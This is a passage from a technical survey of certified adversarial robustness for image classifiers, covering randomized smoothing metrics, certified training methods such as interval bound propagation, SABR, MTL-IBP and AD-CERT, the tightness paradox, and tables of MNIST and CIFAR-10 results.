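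The number of noisy copies also limits the certified distance. With 100,000 copies, it is at most about 3.8s, even if every copy gets the same answer. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) shows how this affects the mean certified distance by comparing two classifiers on a dataset with two equally common classes, with s = 1. One always answers with the same class, so it is right on half the inputs and noise never changes its answer. The other classifies 90% of the noisy copies of every input correctly.

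| Noisy copies per input | Mean radius, constant answer | Mean radius, 90% correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice. With more copies, the constant classifier still ranks higher, because its mean grows without limit while the other classifier's mean cannot exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28.

Progress on inputs that are already easy can raise the mean radius a lot. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius by about 0.7s, as much as raising p from 0 to 0.76. Sun and colleagues found that training methods with better mean radii than plain training with noise had lower p on the hard inputs. Among ten papers at leading conferences that adapted their models and claimed the best results to date, seven based the claim on the mean radius alone. Sun and colleagues recommend publishing the distribution of p over the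 test set, from which readers can compute the certified accuracy at any radius.

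## Training networks to have larger certified distances

Certificates for networks with ordinary training are usually poor. For one such network, Wong and Kolter's bound could not certify any MNIST test image at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. Certified training computes a certificate at every training step and adjusts the weights to improve it.

### From a certificate to a loss

Most classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss. If f_j is the margin against rival class j, the loss on one image is

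log(1 + Σ_j e^(−f_j)).

Training for robustness means minimising the largest loss in the ball of radius ε, which is as hard to compute as the exact distance. Because the loss falls whenever a margin grows, replacing each margin f_j with a proven lower bound over the ball gives an upper bound on that largest loss. The steps that compute this upper bound are differentiable almost everywhere, so ordinary backpropagation gives its gradient with respect to the weights.

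Adversarial training instead uses the loss at an input that an attack has found, which is at most the true worst loss. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, argue that it is safer to minimise an upper bound on the worst loss, because minimising a lower bound can lead to weights for which the attack merely fails. An optimiser that minimises an upper bound tends to avoid weights for which the bound is loose, since a loose bound overstates their loss.

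At the origin of the example network, with an ℓ∞ radius of 1, the loss depends on the margin as follows:

| Margin used | Value | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| at the input itself | 2 | 0.13 |
| true minimum in the ball | 0 | 0.69 |
| triangle relaxation | −1 | 1.31 |
| intervals | −2 | 2.13 |

Lowering such a loss can enlarge the true distance, or it can merely close the gap between the distance and the certificate. To see both effects, give the network two adjustable weights, a and t:

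f(x) = 2 − a·max(0, x1 + t·x2) − a·max(0, x1 − t·x2).

The example network has a = t = 1. For any t between 0 and 1, the true ℓ∞ distance from the origin is 1/a. Interval bounds certify a distance of 1/(a(1 + t)), and the triangle relaxation certifies 2/(a(2 + t)). Lowering a moves the decision boundary away from the origin. Lowering t doesn't change the true distance, but it raises both certified distances until they equal the true distance at t = 0.

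One gradient step of size 0.1 on the triangle loss changes a to 0.78 and t to 0.93. The certificate rises from 0.67 to 0.88 and the true distance from 1 to 1.28. The step also shows how this training can reduce accuracy. The network used to assign the point (1.1, 0) to the rival class and now assigns it to the other class, which is an error if the point really belongs to the rival class.

### Wong and Kolter's robust loss

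Wong and Kolter trained networks by running their backward pass for all rival classes at once and putting the resulting bounds into the loss. The table gives error rates with and without this training. HAR is a dataset of human activity recordings, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Training | Test error | Error under PGD | Proven limit on the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
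| MNIST, 0.1 | ordinary | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | robust loss | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | ordinary | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | robust loss | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| HAR, 0.05 | ordinary | 4.95% | 63.82% | 81.56% |
| HAR, 0.05 | robust loss | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | ordinary | 16.01% | 83.43% | 100% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | robust loss | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

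The MNIST limit is less than 1.5 percentage points above the exact value that Tjeng and colleagues computed. The training raises test error only slightly on MNIST but more than doubles it on Fashion-MNIST. For SVHN, the paper's text gives an error of 34.52% under attack and a limit of 42.09%, both slightly higher than the values in its table.

Training the MNIST network took about five hours on one graphics processor, which Wong and Kolter estimate is two to three orders of magnitude longer than ordinary training. Most of the extra time is spent computing the pre-activation bounds.

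### A semidefinite penalty on the weights

At about the same time, Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer using a certificate that depends only on the weights. Like Fast-Lip, it bounds the largest ℓ1 norm of the margin's gradient. If the hidden layer has weights W and the output weights are w, the gradient is Wᵀdiag(w)s, where s lists the slopes of the units. Each slope lies between 0 and 1, and the certificate covers every such s, even those no input produces. Finding the largest ℓ1 norm is a non-convex quadratic problem, similar to the NP-hard problem of cutting a graph into two parts with as many edges as possible between them. A semidefinite programme gives an upper bound on this norm.

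In the example network the largest norm is 2, and the semidefinite bound on it is 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41. The margin at the origin is 2, so the certified radius there is 2/2.41 ≈ 0.83, the same as from the later semidefinite relaxation for deeper networks. But the bound is the same at every input, so the certified radius is also 0.83 at (−1, 0), where the margin is again 2 but the true ℓ∞ distance is 1.5.

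In return, each pair of classes needs only one semidefinite programme, however many images there are. Training adds a multiple of the programme's value to the ordinary loss. To avoid solving the programme at every step, Raghunathan and colleagues use its dual,

D·λ⁺(M − diag(c)) + Σ max(c_i, 0),

where M is a matrix built from the weights, D is its number of rows and λ⁺ is its largest eigenvalue, or zero if that is negative. Any vector c gives a valid upper bound, so gradient descent can improve c and the weights together. Each step needs only the eigenvector of the largest eigenvalue, and the current c supplies a certificate whenever training stops.

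On MNIST at radius 0.1, the trained network had a test error of 4.2%, and its error under any attack within that radius was proven to be at most 35%. A later relaxation by the same group showed that much of the gap between these two figures came from a loose certificate.

The experiments in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* also covered ordinary training, adversarial training and two common penalties on the size of the weights. The certificate was fairly tight for the network trained with a penalty on the squared weights, but PGD often fooled that network. The adversarially trained network resisted PGD, but its certificate was far from the attack result. Only training on the certificate produced a network that was both robust and reasonably well certified.

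### Pushing region edges and the boundary away

Croce and colleagues, in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, turned the one-region test into a penalty. Let d_B be the distance from a training image to the edge of its linear region, and d_D the distance to the local decision boundary, with a minus sign if the network misclassifies the image. The penalty is

max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D),

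so it vanishes once both distances reach their targets γ_B and γ_D. At (0.2, 0) in the example network, d_B is 0.14 and d_D is 0.8 in the ℓ2 norm. With both targets at 0.3, only the edge is too close, and the penalty is 0.53.

Moving only the nearest edge would make training slow, because another edge is usually just slightly farther away. Croce and colleagues therefore average the penalty over several of the nearest edges and boundaries, and use fewer of them as training goes on.

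Pushing the edges away also makes more units stable around each image, which helps other certification methods. On an MNIST network with ordinary training, the mixed-integer solver, limited to two minutes per image, ran for almost 2,000 minutes on 1,000 images and certified 1% of them at radius 0.1. On networks trained with the penalty, it took between 35 and 79 minutes, depending on the penalty's weight, and certified at least 99.3%.

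### A penalty on curvature

For smooth networks, Singla and Feizi add γK to the loss, where K is their bound on the curvature of the margin and γ sets the strength of the penalty. K is computed from the weights and their spectral norms. The gradient of a spectral norm is the outer product of the matrix's leading left and right singular vectors. Since the weights change little in one training step, a single round of power iteration per step keeps these vectors up to date.

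The penalty alone had a large effect on sigmoid networks for MNIST. These are the certified accuracies at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, counting the output layer as a layer:

| Layers | Ordinary training | Penalty, γ = 0.01 | Penalty and worst-case inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 54.17% | 83.53% | 95.59% |
| 3 | 0.00% | 88.33% | 94.99% |
| 4 | 0.00% | 89.61% | 93.41% |

In the last column, training also replaced each image with the worst point in the ball according to the dual problem. Standard accuracy (the accuracy on unperturbed images) stayed above 97% in all nine cases.

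Singla and Feizi then compared this full method, on softplus networks and at the larger radius of 1.58, with Wong and Kolter's loss and CROWN-IBP (a mixture of interval and linear bounds described below). The last two columns show whichever of those two did better.

| Layers | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Standard, best rival | Certified, best rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 98.68% | 69.79% | 89.49% | 44.96% |
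| 3 | 97.43% | 57.78% | 87.77% | 44.74% |
| 4 | 95.60% | 53.19% | 90.17% | 44.66% |

The lead shrinks with depth, as expected, since the curvature bound loosens with every layer. It is also smaller on Fashion-MNIST, where the certified accuracies are 54.39%, 53.4% and 49.6%, compared with about 48% to 49% for the best competing method.

All these networks are small and fully connected, and Singla and Feizi left CIFAR-10 out of the comparison because such networks do badly on it. By default the certificates again cover only the runner-up class. Singla and Feizi describe certifying 150 randomly chosen images that the network classified correctly, which would give each certified accuracy a sampling error of about four percentage points. But none of the three percentages corresponds to a whole number of images out of 150, so it is unclear how many images were used.

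### Interval training and the tightness paradox

Interval training, often called interval bound propagation (IBP), puts the interval bound on each margin into the loss. It needs only two numbers per unit and no backward pass through the relaxation. CROWN-IBP computes the pre-activation bounds by interval arithmetic and uses one CROWN pass for the final margins. The published training method starts with the CROWN-IBP bound and gradually moves to the pure interval bound.

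In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) tested the expectation that tighter relaxations train better networks. They compared five relaxations, using each one both to train a network and to certify it. They measured tightness as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius for a single MNIST network with ordinary training. In the table, hBox is a hybrid that uses intervals for unstable units and exact expressions for stable ones, and CROWN-IBP keeps its first bound throughout. The certified accuracies are for convolutional networks.

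| Relaxation | Tightness | MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Loss has jumps | Loss is sensitive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% | no | no |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% | yes | no |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% | yes | yes |
| Fast-Lin | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% | no | yes |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory | yes | yes |

Intervals are the loosest relaxation, but training with them produces the best network in both columns. The same was true in three of the four other settings tested. The exception was a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, where CROWN-IBP reached 41.1% and intervals reached 40.4%.

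When training with a tighter relaxation certifies fewer images than training with a looser one, the optimisation must be at fault. With the weights that are best for the looser relaxation, the tighter one certifies every image that the looser one does. Its own best weights must therefore certify at least as many images, but gradient descent evidently doesn't find them.

### Jumps and sensitivity

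Jovanović and colleagues propose two reasons, shown in the last two columns of the table. One is that some relaxations make the loss discontinuous in the weights. Suppose a unit receives x + w, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is a trainable weight, and the network outputs 1 + max(0, x + w). For w between −1 and 1, the smallest output is 1. CROWN's rule for the lower line gives the correct bound of 1 as long as w is at most 0. Just above 0, the rule switches to the line y = z, and the bound drops to w, which is close to 0. The bound is constant to the left of the jump, so its gradient there is zero and doesn't reflect the drop. Intervals and Fast-Lin have no such jumps, because their bounds for an unstable unit approach those for a stable one as the unit becomes stable.

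Sensitivity describes how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. Jovanović and colleagues move the first layer's weights by δ along the gradient and write the bound as a ratio of two polynomials in δ. The interval bound is piecewise linear. For Fast-Lin and CROWN, every slope u/(u − l) raises the degree of the polynomials, and later layers multiply that degree. In the worst case, it can reach 60,000 for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units. Functions of this kind can have many local optima. In one example, gradient descent on Fast-Lin's bound stopped at a poor local optimum, while gradient descent on the interval bound reached a better value, even though Fast-Lin's bound was tighter at every point along the way.

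Both effects appeared on real networks. CROWN's bound had the most jumps on a five-layer MNIST network, and Fast-Lin's loss was already very sensitive early in training. Still, this evidence is a correlation over five methods that differ from one another in several ways.

A more direct experiment keeps the relaxation simple and adds jumps on purpose. Jovanović and colleagues loosened the interval bounds by a fixed amount ω before each ReLU layer. In other versions the added amount varied between 0 and ω in a sawtooth pattern, which makes the bounds tighter than with the fixed amount but discontinuous. These are the certified accuracies on MNIST, averaged over four runs:

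| Loosening | ω = 0.5 | ω = 1 | ω = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fixed amount, no jumps | 82.0% | 80.0% | 45.4% |
| sawtooth, one jump per unit length | 83.1% | 81.8% | 73.8% |
| sawtooth, 1,000 jumps per unit length | 81.9% | 57.0% | 11.3% |

Training with the tighter bound produces a better network when there are few jumps, but a much worse one when there are many. The 11.3% is about what a network that always answers "1" would get. So discontinuity can matter more than tightness, but only when there are many large jumps.

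The relaxations proved hard to repair. Always using the line y = z in CROWN removes the jump described above but creates another where a unit becomes permanently off. Removing both jumps makes the relaxation much looser. Jovanović and colleagues tried many such modifications, and none trained a better network than intervals did. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) builds on their diagnosis but smooths the loss instead of changing the relaxation. If this makes tight relaxations competitive, it supports the view that they train poorly because of the shape of the loss.

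Researchers had earlier proposed less specific explanations, some suggesting that tight relaxations restrict the network too much and others that they are hard to optimise. According to Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, later work also showed that interval training makes the interval bounds tight, which training with other relaxations does not. In the example above, interval training does this by driving the weight t towards 0, where the interval bound is exact.

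### Mixing attacks with bounds

Interval training restricts a network heavily, because the weights must keep even a very loose bound small. Since about 2022, the most successful methods have relaxed this demand by mixing the interval loss with adversarial training. Melis and colleagues describe the main ones:

- SABR runs an attack and then propagates intervals only from a small box around the attacked image, inside the full ball.
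- TAPS uses intervals for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest.
- MTL-IBP minimises (1 − α) times the loss under attack plus α times the interval loss.
- CC-DIST adds a teacher, a second network that has already had adversarial training, and trains the new network to imitate the teacher's internal features.

None of these losses is a valid upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust. A verifier such as α,β-CROWN is run after training to prove robustness.

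AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, also uses a teacher but trains the new network to match the teacher's output probabilities. The loss measures how far the new network's probabilities on the attacked image differ from the teacher's on the clean image. AD-CERT adds the interval loss with weight α. Ordinary cross-entropy always decreases as the margin grows, whereas matching the teacher sets a finite target. If the teacher gives 90% to the correct class and 5% to a rival, the target margin is log(0.90/0.05) ≈ 2.9.

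The best weight α for the interval loss is small. Melis and colleagues varied α between 0.0005 and 0.05 on a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes. As α fell, standard accuracy and accuracy under attack rose steadily, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply.

### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

These are the best results that Melis and colleagues list for CIFAR-10 in the ℓ∞ norm. SortNet is an architecture in which no layer can enlarge a change to its input. All the other rows show results for seven-layer ReLU networks.

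| Method | Standard, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Standard, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| intervals only | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| CC-DIST | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% |

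The highest certified accuracies are therefore 65.08% at radius 2/255 and 40.39% at 8/255. Ordinarily trained residual networks classify about 95% of the unperturbed test images correctly, roughly 40 percentage points more than a certified network at the larger radius. The small undefended network of Croce and colleagues, with two convolutional layers, reached only 75.4%, so it is a poor baseline for measuring this loss of accuracy. At least 91% of the images were either misclassified by that network or had an adversarial example within 2/255.

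Training with both adversarial attacks and interval bounds raised certified accuracy by nine percentage points at a perturbation radius of 2/255. At 8/255 it raised certified accuracy by about half a point, or 56 of the 10,000 test images, but standard accuracy rose by five points.

Differences between recent methods are small enough to depend on tuning. *CTBENCH* (2024) retrained the main methods with the same schedule and verifier, tuned them with equal care, and found that the advantage claimed for newer methods shrank considerably. Most of the figures in the table come from that benchmark, but CC-DIST's are its author's own. When Melis and colleagues trained CC-DIST themselves, with their own teacher, its certified accuracy at 2/255 was 59.80% instead of 64.60%. They say further tuning of CC-DIST might narrow that difference.

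### Larger distances or easier proofs

A higher certified accuracy does not by itself mean that the true distances have grown. To prove that they have, the limit on the new network's robust error must lie below the error that an attack has demonstrated on the old one. Croce and colleagues computed such bounds on 1,000 test images with attacks, Wong and Kolter's bound and the mixed-integer solver. These are their results for convolutional networks in the ℓ∞ norm:

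| Dataset and radius | Training | Test error | Robust error, at least | Robust error, at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0.1 | ordinary | 0.91% | 74.0% | 100% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | adversarial | 0.82% | 3.0% | 100% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Wong and Kolter | 1.26% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | region penalty and adversarial | 1.19% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | ordinary | 24.63% | 91.0% | 100% |
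| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | adversarial | 27.04% | 52.5% | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wong and Kolter | 38.91% | 46.6% | 48.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | region penalty and adversarial | 35.38% | 47.9% | 54.2% |

Certified training makes networks more robust than ordinary training does on both datasets. On MNIST, at least 74% of the images have an error within the radius after ordinary training, and at most 4.4% do after certified training. The comparison with adversarial training is closer. On CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter's network is provably more robust than the adversarially trained one, with errors within the radius for at most 48.0% of the images rather than at least 52.5%, but it misclassifies 12 percentage points more of the unperturbed images. On MNIST, the adversarially trained network may be as robust as the certified ones or far less so, because the bounds on its share of images with such errors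 are 3.0% and 100%.

The region penalty can be split in the same way. Croce and colleagues trained some networks with both of its terms and others with only the term that pushes the decision boundary away. For networks with one hidden layer, the mean ℓ2 distance lies between these certificates and attack bounds:

| Dataset | Boundary term only | Both terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.35 to 1.69 | 0.69 to 1.69 |
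| Fashion-MNIST | 0.31 to 1.30 | 0.50 to 0.85 |
| traffic signs | 0.48 to 0.63 | 0.69 to 0.69 |

On the traffic signs, the new certificate exceeds the old attack bound, so pushing the region edges away increased the true mean distance. On MNIST, the certificate doubled while the attack bound stayed the same, which suggests that the network mainly became easier to certify. On Fashion-MNIST, the certificate rose and the attack bound fell by a third, so the true distance may well have shrunk.

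Melis and colleagues compare each AD-CERT network with its teacher, using AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, accuracy under attack was 72.41% for the teacher and 68.39% for the AD-CERT network. At 8/255, it was 41.99% and 36.69%. The AD-CERT networks are thus probably less robust than their teachers, but most of their remaining robustness can be proved. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the AD-CERT network's certified accuracy of 93.98% is higher than the teacher's 93.83% accuracy under attack, so the AD-CERT network is provably more robust on this test set, by at least 15 images.

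The CIFAR-10 comparison remains open because nobody has certified the teachers. Melis and colleagues estimated the teachers' certified accuracy at about zero, but they tried only ten images per teacher, for at most 1,000 seconds each. Failing on all ten is still compatible with a certified accuracy of up to about 25%.
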